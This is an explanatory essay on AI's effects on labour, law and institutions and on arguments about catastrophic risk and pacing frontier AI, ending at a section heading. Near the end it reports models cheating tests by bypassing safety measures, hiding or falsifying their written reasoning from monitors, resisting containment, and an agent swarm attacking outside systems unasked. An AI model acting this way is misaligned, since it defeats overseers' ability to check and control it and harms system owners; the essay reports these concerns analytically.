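Machines have been taking over tasks for more than 200 years, yet workers' share of income in the United States rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century. Workers also tend to receive a larger share in rich countries, which automate more. In 2020 the share was about 60 per cent in Northern America and 43 per cent in Northern Africa. Acemoglu and colleagues think this is mostly because new tasks were created. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

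The balance has since worsened. Between 1981 and 2016, labour's share of value added (roughly what firms earn after paying for materials) in American manufacturing fell from 74 to 46 per cent. Across the economy, labour's share of income fell from 58 to 52 per cent. New work kept appearing, but much of it was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often require a degree, which most of the people whom automation displaced from factories and offices didn't have.

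These figures are consistent with the theory but don't prove it. The Economic Policy Institute, in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, attributes weak wage growth to policies that gave employers too much power, and argues that technology had little to do with it. Andreessen could also cite the six-in-ten figure as evidence for his view, since most of that new work appeared without anyone setting out to create it. But the history supports him less on who benefits and when. British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century, and wages recovered only later, when railways, new industries and offices created demand for new skills.

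### The Turing Trap and the Turing Transformation

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether people could tell its answers from a human's. Brynjolfsson thinks AI researchers have aimed at imitating people ever since, and that this could reduce workers' political power as well as their wages. Employees can demand good pay and a say in decisions when a firm can't do without their knowledge. Once a machine can supply that knowledge, the machine's owner no longer needs the employees.

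A government could still share out the owner's profits, but the people who depended on them would have little power to object if the payments stopped. Brynjolfsson calls this the Turing Trap, because people who have lost their power have no way to get it back. He compares it with free trade, where economists proposed compensating the workers who lost out, but the winners gained power and broke the bargain. Drago has the same worry about Mechanize's plan for people to live on government support.

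Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply in *The Turing Transformation* that automating one person's task can make another person more useful. Most trainee taxi drivers in London spent three or four years memorising the streets. Phone maps then made this knowledge free. Taxi drivers' wages fell, but millions of other drivers who couldn't navigate could now do the job. In a call centre, AI that suggested answers helped the newest and least productive agents most, and the best agents very little. If AI could diagnose patients, America's 760,000 doctors might lose out, but its three million nurses could do more.

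Their model has a hard task and an easy task, and a firm needs equal amounts of both. Suppose one skilled worker can do both and produces $100 worth of goods a day. Two other workers can do only the easy task, so the firm has no use for them and they earn $60 each elsewhere. If an AI takes over the hard task, all three workers can spend the whole day on the easy one. Each then produces $150 worth of goods, after some loss from splitting the tasks between worker and AI. If the AI costs $30 per worker and firms compete to hire, everyone's pay can rise to $120. The skilled worker no longer earns more than the other two, whose pay has doubled.

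The result changes if the AI's owner has no competitors and can charge $90. That leaves $60 per worker, and the two newcomers gain nothing. Agrawal and colleagues concede that AI companies might keep the gains in this way. They also accept that wages could fall if all the workers already had the skill, because the AI would then bring nobody new into the job.

They add that tools that do things no person can do have often increased inequality. Computers and the internet made well-educated people more productive, while many middle-income office jobs disappeared. They would therefore like engineers to look for skills that earn unusually high incomes and build machines that let many more people benefit from those skills.

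Acemoglu and colleagues also discuss the taxi example and agree on most of the facts. By their estimate, American taxi drivers and chauffeurs earned 67 per cent of the average income in 2000 and 55 per cent in 2018, while ride-hailing apps let in many people who preferred the work to their alternatives. They still don't call the apps pro-worker, because drivers' expertise lost its value. The more serious problem for the Turing Transformation is that newcomers gain only while there is useful work left for them to do, and driverless taxis are now automating the easy task, driving, as well.

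### Why companies might build the wrong tools

A tool that makes workers more productive should also make money, so Acemoglu and colleagues have to explain why companies don't build more such tools. They admit that there are no authoritative figures on how much effort goes into each kind of AI, and that their evidence is anecdotal.

One explanation is that managers may automate to weaken their workers' bargaining position, even if output falls. Suppose a product earns a firm $100 million, and workers get $60 million of that because only they know how to make the product. An inferior machine might reduce the total to $95 million but let the firm pay workers $50 million. The owners would gain $5 million and the workers would lose $10 million. The paper cites evidence that firms target automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. Managers fighting a union have a similar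 motive.

Developers have their own reasons to favor automation. The leading AI companies already know how to build and sell automation software, and start-ups tend to make what those companies will buy. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame what they see as an ideology that treats artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that exceed all human capabilities, as the field's highest aim. Anyone who expects AGI within a few years will see little point in building tools for workers it would soon replace. Acemoglu and colleagues consider AGI distant and call it foolish to plan as if it were certain. But if AGI does arrive that soon, the developers who expected it will have forecast correctly, and their choice to focus on automation won't have been a market failure.

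Gans asks what the market fails to price. For fossil fuels the answer was pollution, but he can't find an equally clear one for AI. The clumsy machine is a reasonable answer, because its owners profit by making the economy smaller. Brynjolfsson offers other answers. Job losses harm whole communities as well as the people who lose their jobs, and firms train too few workers because competitors may hire them away. American tax law also favours automation. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains.

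### The nine policies

Acemoglu and colleagues consider nine ways for governments to change this. Governments could buy AI that supports staff in health care and education, where they already pay much of the cost. They could hire their own AI experts, fund research on how people and AI work together, and offer prizes for useful tools. They could also tax hiring no more heavily than equipment and software, enforce competition law, give workers a say in how firms use AI, stop firms from training models on workers' expertise without paying for it, and loosen occupational licensing.

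The usual objection is that officials can't tell in advance which tools will help workers. *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, makes this point, and Tadepalli's *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* (2026) gives good examples. Fertiliser automates nothing, but it made food cheaper without making people eat much more, so farms needed fewer workers. Cash machines took over part of a bank teller's job, yet they led banks to open more branches, which helped tellers keep their jobs. Teller jobs declined later, when smartphones let customers bank without visiting a branch.

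Some of the paper's own examples support Tadepalli. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively approve of a search tool at the US patent office, but only if it lets examiners do deeper work and not just the same work faster. They compare an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks with the app that Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They suspect the technology is much the same and say the difference is the employer's intention. A prize committee could inspect the software but would have trouble predicting how employers would use it.

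Tadepalli finds the policies on tax, competition, workers' voice, expertise and licensing coherent, but considers them redistribution under another name. Brynjolfsson also doubts that any official could sort technologies in advance, and prefers broad incentives that work like a carbon tax. Autor may not want much more than that. He spoke at the paper's launch of steering AI "modestly" towards what seems socially beneficial, according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026). Taxing wages and software equally would be a modest step, and would not require anyone to predict how many mechanics a new tool will put out of work.

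## The view that benefits depend on how AI is deployed

Acemoglu and colleagues want companies to build different tools, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, care more about how people use existing ones. Their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that people can keep AI under control and that it will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. They still think AI is a major technology. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) puts it on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

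That September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restated the pair's thesis that many steps lie between a gain in capability and its effects on society, and that both benefits and harms appear when people deploy the technology. If so, people can intervene at many points after a model exists, and they need to worry less about how fast models improve.

### From invention to diffusion

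Narayanan and Kapoor divide the chain into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as a program that helps people write code. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion, the last stage, may require firms to reorganise or governments to change the law.

Each stage has a different limit on its speed. Inventors depend on computing power and tend to crowd around popular ideas. They neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades. Product developers need experience from real use, which is slow to collect when mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve through a similar cycle of practice and correction. Adoption can go only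 as fast as people change their habits. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Diffusion can stall because many parties have to change together, which is one reason air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays in adopting AI where errors do serious harm. They examined about 50 uses of predictive optimisation, in which organisations make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals that tried a more complex model for predicting sepsis found that it missed two thirds of cases.

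Their main historical example is electrification, which they take from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed it found that it didn't make their factories much more efficient. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around the production line. They also had to give workers more autonomy and change how they hired and trained them. Nobody knew in advance how to do this, so firms in many industries had to experiment.

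AI may spread faster than electricity did. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that better comparisons are social media, search engines and smartphones, which took off within years. People don't need to rebuild anything to open a chatbot. But the guide argues that "deployment is not diffusion", because having access to a tool is different from using it well. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on a given day. Use of these models rose sharply after OpenAI made ChatGPT select the model automatically. A developer can evidently remove some barriers with one update, though not others, such as a hospital's procedures.

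### Test scores and usefulness

GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is very weak evidence that it could do a lawyer's job. The exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at recalling. Lawyers also have to decide which arguments to make and what a client needs, and examiners can't easily mark those decisions because good lawyers disagree about them.

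Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, tend to use tasks with clear right answers. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to score, but automating it would change the profession much less than automating the preparation of a court filing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the only sure way to learn whether a product is useful is to build it and test it with professionals in realistic conditions, as the Kenyan trial of AI advice for clinical officers did.

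Harder benchmarks would solve only part of the problem. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) write a model's score as *s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*, where *q* is the model's true quality, *ξ* is a systematic bias, *ε* is random noise and *B* is the validity of the benchmark. As models improve, they all answer the easy questions correctly, and only questions near the limit of their ability still distinguish them. *B* then falls, so the noise term *ε*/*B* grows. New, difficult questions raise *B* again, though few experts can write them. But if the benchmark measures the wrong skill, the error is in *ξ*, and harder questions of the same kind leave it unchanged.

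### Capability and power

People who fear superintelligent AI often rank species by intelligence and place a future machine far above humans. Narayanan and Kapoor think power is more important, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. Modern people are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one more such tool, so the sensible comparison is between AI and people who are using AI.

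Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. They hope to stop capable systems from gaining dangerous power by borrowing methods from other kinds of engineering. One is the principle of least privilege, which gives a system only the access its task requires. Even a model that could plan a fraudulent bank transfer perfectly can't make one without access to an account. Audits, automatic cut-offs and reversible actions add protection. They expect supervising AI to become a larger part of people's jobs, just as factory workers came to supervise machines.

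*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this makes human superiority true by definition, since any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people who use AI. Chess shows that people using AI don't always outperform AI alone. After losing to a computer in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of one human and one machine, and for years maintained that they could beat the best machine. By about 2013, the human contributed nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that chess rewards fast calculation and most work doesn't. Their case for limiting a system's access doesn't depend on who is right, but it does require organisations to keep those limits even when giving the system more access would save money.

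Businesses sometimes have good reason to be careful. Waymo developed self-driving cars cautiously and now leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence to operate, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. When a car hits someone, it is easy to tell whose car it was. Harm from social media is much harder to trace to a product, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that neither the market nor regulators have dealt with it well. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media, so on their view, deployment won't necessarily go well by itself.

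### Why cheaper legal work may not make law cheaper

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, apply the argument to American law. They distinguish the inputs to legal work (such as lawyers' hours) from its outputs (such as contracts and court filings) and from the outcomes clients want (such as a settled dispute). AI can make outputs much cheaper, but they see three reasons why outcomes might stay expensive.

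One obstacle is regulation. More than 70 per cent of people sued over debts lose because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit. New York offers a form with boxes to tick, but the options include terms such as "laches", a defence based on the other side's delay. The charity Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form. State law forbids people without a licence from giving legal advice, so Upsolve went to court for protection. It won at first, but an appeals court overturned the ruling. An AI model could explain the form to everyone, but whoever offered it might face the same legal risk.

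The second reason is that lawyers compete. Suppose each side in a lawsuit spends $100,000 on ten motions, and AI then halves the cost of a motion. If both sides respond by filing twenty motions, each still spends $100,000, and neither is more likely to win. Lawyers who bill by the hour have little reason to file fewer.

Curl and colleagues cite discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, as a precedent. Lawyers can use it to wear opponents down. One team printed its documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper to make them difficult and nauseating to read. Digital search could have made discovery cheaper, but computers also produced far more documents to demand and search. Among Fortune 200 companies, litigation costs in large cases rose from an average of $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. One association of defence lawyers estimated that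 parties handed over more than a thousand pages for every page shown at trial.

These figures are weak evidence that digitisation failed to lower costs. Companies may have faced more lawsuits, and the data end in 2008. Curl and colleagues say the evidence on discovery is too limited for firm causal claims. The evidence from contracts is also ambiguous. Merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 pages between 1996 and 2016, but the legal scholar John Coates thinks the extra pages deal with real risks.

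The third reason is that people have to make the decisions. If AI makes it cheap to sue, more cases will reach the courts, and the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel estimates their volume will grow two- to fivefold. Judges would then take longer or leave more of the work to assistants. AI could help judges too, and an early report from Brazil suggests it is speeding up the courts there. Curl and colleagues still want human judges to decide cases, which they acknowledge is a moral position and not an empirical finding.

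The argument about competition is much less convincing for people who currently have no lawyer. Debt collectors already use software to file lawsuits cheaply, so an AI adviser would help defendants catch up before it started any arms race. AI could also lower legal fees by taking over office work. In a 2017 survey, lawyers spent only 2.3 hours of an eight-hour day on billable work, and much of the rest on finding clients and handling administration and payments.

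Governments can change much of this. Arizona now lets people who aren't lawyers own law firms, and the number of businesses licensed under the new rules rose from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah tried a similar scheme and received only 20 complaints. After lawyers and business groups objected, Utah's supreme court tightened the entry requirements, and the number of participating businesses fell from 39 to 11. Curl and colleagues also suggest that courts appoint neutral experts, instead of each side hiring its own, and that governments pay for more judges.

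### Who bears the cost of simplification

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly ask how quickly AI's effects will arrive, while the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi ask who will gain and lose. In *AI as Social Technology*, published in May 2026, they compare AI with markets and bureaucracies. All three help large numbers of strangers to coordinate by replacing a complicated reality with a simple summary, which Farrell and Shalizi call a coarse-graining. A price summarises what it takes to make a product, a census category summarises a person, and a language model summarises an enormous body of human writing.

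Every summary leaves something out, and the omission can harm some people more than others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers no longer had to inspect each load. This made trade easier, but the owners of grain elevators exploited the grades by buying poor grain cheaply and mixing in just enough good grain to sell the whole load at the higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how, because the system looked like a technical matter.

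AI models have a similar weakness. Developers train them to do well on average, which means accepting worse results in rare cases to get better results in common ones. So people whose circumstances are unusual, or about whom little has been written, are more likely to get a bad answer, and the model may give no sign that its answer is unreliable. A welfare office using such a model could become faster and more accurate overall while treating these people worse than before.

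Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that AI could replace officials by carrying out a leader's orders more faithfully. During the Depression, an American agency had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. No calculation can settle how much of one goal is worth giving up for the other, so officials have to keep making political choices at every level. AI might not give leaders more accurate information either. Chinese provincial officials already manipulate the statistics their superiors use to judge them. If those superiors relied on AI-written reports, the officials could manipulate the documents the AI reads.

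Farrell and Shalizi don't measure any of these effects, and they say that nobody yet knows whether AI will strengthen central governments or their subordinates. But they identify a problem that adoption figures don't show, since a tool can spread quickly and work well for most people while its errors harm a minority.

### Could AI agents remove the human bottlenecks?

All these arguments assume that people will keep doing some of the work. The blogger theahura (2026) writes in *AI is not a normal technology* of never having heard a good reason why AI couldn't do any particular thing a human does, including managing other AI systems. If AI still lacks a skill, developers can pay people to record themselves using that skill and train the next model on the recordings. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that slow adoption reflects how institutions behave and is weak evidence about AI's eventual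 effect on society.

The guide answers that many of the limits lie outside the AI system. An AI that improved its own design would still have to wait for a clinical trial or a change in the law. So Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, to produce superintelligence. But they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves such self-improvement.

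In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (June 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something the team can vouch for. AI has taken over most of the writing. In a study they cite of 100,000 developers, AI agents increased the amount of code eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent. They expect people to keep the other two jobs, because once AI can make a certain decision equally well for every competitor, firms will look for an advantage in harder decisions, and because somebody has to be accountable when the software fails.

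Narayanan and Kapoor also find few layoffs caused by AI. New York State asks companies to report whether automation contributed to a mass layoff, and by late May 2026 only one had said yes. That company accounted for 46 of about 25,000 lost jobs. But companies may have reasons not to admit it, and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI reduces hiring more than it causes layoffs. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that employment of American software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than they would have expected without AI.

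The point about decisions doesn't really answer theahura, because AI could learn to make the harder decisions too. Accountability is a better reply, because a legislature can require a human judge or a human signature however good the software becomes. But the human role then depends on political choice, and a company whose rivals have stopped checking their AI's work will be tempted to do the same. The choice can also be a bad one, as in New York, where licensing rules keep humans in charge of legal advice and many debtors get none.

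In his July keynote, Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. By November, he and his colleagues were preparing to look for early signs of such a break. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation that will regularly test whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In its first test, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

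They also criticise people who point to a bottleneck without considering how to ease it. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, the next question is how to make trials faster without making them less safe. They accuse many heads of AI companies of ignoring such obstacles and link to Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example. This is a little unfair, because Amodei lists the obstacles in that essay and has since proposed reforms to drug trials.

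### The predictions of 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would continue to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. The long delays in bringing AI to NHS chest scans fit that prediction. By June 2026, however, they were calling adoption in software "exceptionally rapid". They note that software has very few regulatory barriers, which supports their theory but also means that AI doesn't always spread slowly.

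They also predicted that people would spend more of their working time supervising AI, and in programming this has largely happened. The developer Simon Willison reports being mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning from overseeing agents. In one study of coding sessions, developers kept only 44 per cent of the code that agents wrote, although they had volunteered and may not be typical.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would far surpass people at relatively few real-world mental tasks, mostly those where speed matters, as in chess. The clearest evidence against this comes from mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. It is hard to argue that the mathematicians were merely too slow, though Narayanan and Kapoor could say that pure mathematics is not a real-world task.

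They predicted more specifically that AI would not clearly outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that later results are already refuting both predictions. For persuasion, it cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, when given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-to-one debates. This result counts against the prediction, but people in the debates had nothing to lose by changing their minds, so it doesn't directly test whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests.

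The essay reports that language models had overtaken the median member of the public at forecasting but were still about 20 per cent behind the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the comparison, projects that the models will match the best forecasters by mid-2027. A clear lead after that, rather than just parity, would refute the prediction.

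## The view that capability itself adds danger

Narayanan and Kapoor would control AI mainly by limiting what people let it do. Other writers think that some capabilities make disaster more likely whoever holds them. Careful deployment then gives only partial protection, because one reckless user among thousands may be enough to cause a disaster, and because a model can do damage in training or testing, before anyone deploys it. On this view, the order of inventions and the time between them also matter. A way to make vaccines within weeks is worth far more if it exists before terrorists can design a virus than if it arrives five years after they can.

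### The order of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that societies should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten human survival, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. He called this differential technological development. It does not require stopping any invention forever. If a weapon and the defence against it are both coming, people gain a lot by getting the defence first.

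In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that "by default destroys the civilization that invents it" (quoted in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*). Nobody has drawn one yet, but Bostrom attributes this to luck, since inventors often can't tell a ball's colour before drawing it and can't put it back afterwards.

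Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. It requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a large industrial effort can produce, but physicists didn't know this when Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines a world in which a bomb needs only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, the United States would have more than 300 people willing and able to do it.

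Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a condition in which police can't reliably prevent crimes planned in secret, no authority can make all countries cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation if they could. The remedies he considers include global government and surveillance of everyone at all times, and he acknowledges that these could bring tyranny. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

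Bostrom's urn metaphor is misleading in one respect, because inventions change how dangerous other inventions are. Modern medicine has made a man-made pandemic less threatening than it would have been in 1900. This supports Bostrom's earlier advice about the order of inventions. It also weakens the case for constant surveillance, since good enough defences could make an otherwise catastrophic invention survivable.

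Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, built a programme on this idea in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for most technology but makes an exception for AI, because machines more intelligent than people could replace them. He calls the programme "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration. He favours sturdier infrastructure, protection against disease, secure software, and tools that help people judge what is true. Cleaner indoor air, for example, protects people from a new virus whether it came from a laboratory or an animal. Buterin also wants these defences to be decentralised, because a government powerful enough to stop every dangerous project could itself become dangerous.

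Many AI models don't fit neatly into this programme, since a model that finds flaws in software can help both people who repair them and people who exploit them. Buterin also accepts that defences might not be ready in time. In January 2025 he suggested making developers and users legally liable for harm and, if that proved too weak, creating a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

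### Growth against extinction

How much danger is worth accepting depends on how much people stand to gain. The Stanford economist Charles Jones models this tradeoff in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his model, using advanced AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g*, and each year of use brings a probability *δ* of human extinction. After *T* years, consumption has risen from *c*₀ to *c*₀ · exp(*gT*), and the chance that humanity has survived is exp(−*δT*). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that survivors then enjoy the same standard of living forever. A planner chooses *T* to maximise the chance of survival multiplied by *u*(*c*), the utility, or wellbeing, that people get from that standard of living.

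Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as *δ* · *v*(*c*) is no more than *g*, so the planner should stop when *v*(*c*) reaches *g*/*δ*. Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones calculates it by dividing *u*(*c*) by *c* · *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the wellbeing that one more unit of consumption would add. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so *v* is now roughly 6.

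Jones sets *g* at 10 per cent, five times the American average of the past 150 years, and tries risk figures of 1 and 2 per cent for *δ*, which he calls "completely made up". At 2 per cent, *g*/*δ* is 5, below the starting *v* of 6, so the planner should never start. At 1 per cent, *g*/*δ* is 10, so the planner should continue until people are rich enough for *v* to reach 10.

How long that takes depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists call it risk aversion, because someone who would gain little from more wealth has little reason to gamble for it. If *γ* is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before *v* reaches 10. That takes 40 years, with a one in three chance of extinction along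 the way. If *γ* is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and the accumulated risk is 4 per cent. If *γ* is 3, the planner stops after about two and a half years, with a risk of 2 per cent.

The answers differ so much because utility has a ceiling when *γ* is above 1. If *γ* is 2 and a year of life today is worth 6 units, no amount of wealth can raise that value above 7. People could therefore gain at most 1 unit from greater wealth, but would lose all 6 if humanity went extinct.

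In a second version of the model, the planner decides once and faces all the risk immediately. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 per cent a year or becomes infinite at once, and AI medicine may also raise life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that the planner should accept.

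| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth, lifespan unchanged | Infinite consumption, lifespan unchanged | 10% growth, lifespan doubled | Infinite consumption, lifespan doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Infinite wealth hardly changes the answer for a cautious planner, but longer life changes it enormously. In this model, additional wealth is worth less and less, just as a second car is worth less than the first, but a second century of life is worth as much as the first. Death from cancer and death in an AI disaster also count as the same loss, so a reduction in one can offset an increase in the other.

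Jones notes that his planner is indifferent between a disaster that certainly kills 10 per cent of people and a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies, although the second could also prevent all future generations from existing. Many people would reject that equivalence. Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate in the case with infinite consumption and *γ* at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if lifespans stay the same, but rises from 30 to 91 per cent if they double. The second result depends partly on a constant birth rate, with which longer lives make the population grow faster forever. If the number of births stays constant instead, he finds that a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent for doubled lifespans.

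The model also implies that people will disagree for good reasons. Poor people gain more from growth, so they should accept more danger than people who are already comfortable. In the model, the planner cannot make AI safer, but Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until safety work has lowered the risk. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* adds pauses to the model, and its corrected results of August 2025 favour a pause under some assumptions.

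### Calls to slow down in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully companies train and test their models, and that careful work takes time. He rejects the idea that the risk is fixed, like the odds in a roll of dice.

Amodei's warnings grew more urgent during the year. In January he published the essay "The Adolescence of Technology". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its successors by itself, and that it was "deeply unclear" whether society was mature enough for such power. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he wanted to keep advanced chips from China and wanted laws to stop democratic governments from abusing AI.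 He did not yet ask the industry to slow down in the way he would by autumn.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who signed it, said most signers he knew wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Pacing of the Frontier* in reply to people who treated the letter as a call to stop.

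Amodei joined them in September 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had seen little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He compared learning from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Since then, AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

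He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. In his second essay, published on 30 November, he asks Congress for a law requiring companies to assess risks, submit to audits and let the evaluators work inside them. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the government could also block training or releases, and that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next.

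The 90-day wait between models is meant to prevent runaway self-improvement. Suppose a company needs six months to build a new model, and each model halves the time needed to build its successor. The next models would take three months, then six weeks, then three weeks, and people would soon have no time to test one before the next arrived. The wait would keep them at least 90 days apart, however good they became at research.

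Leaders of other companies made similar appeals that day. Altman, who had expected a gentle singularity, joined his co-founder Greg Brockman in proposing shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. The two warned that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was vastly beyond their understanding. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

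Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has less faith in the companies. In October he published "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies", which urged safety-minded employees to resign. His non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build AI that makes predictions and explains things but doesn't act on its own. This is differential development within AI, since such a system could check the plans of more dangerous ones.

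### Staff doubts about unreleased models

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

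Her sources gave two technical reasons. First, developers improve models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models find more ways to earn the reward by cheating, including by bypassing safety measures. Second, researchers have relied on monitoring models by reading the reasoning they write out before they act, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version. If so, greater capability makes a model harder to check as well as more dangerous when it fails.

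OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even if that hurt the company, and added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Some employees had wanted to do just that with the strongest models. Doing so would keep the models from criminals, but the models could still escape control or speed up the development of even stronger ones.

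The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't inspect the models they describe. But Amodei confirmed part of the account six days later, when he announced that Anthropic had delayed releases and postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. He said no safety incident had caused the delay.

### What a delay would cost

Amodei takes seriously the argument that people die when cures are delayed, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In Jones's model, medical gains are also the best reason to accept a high risk of extinction. But extinction would prevent those gains permanently, while a delay would only postpone them.

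The second version of Jones's model can be used to calculate how much a delay must reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile, although he doesn't do so himself. If *γ* is 2, AI brings 10 per cent growth and doubled lifespans, and the risk is 10 per cent, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk to about 9.5 per cent. A planner who would go ahead with AI today, because 10 per cent is well below the acceptable 29 per cent, should still prefer to wait if a year of safety research would achieve at least that reduction. The practical question is whether it would. If companies used the delay to make their next models more capable, lives would be lost for very little gain in safety.

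### Whether rivals would slow down

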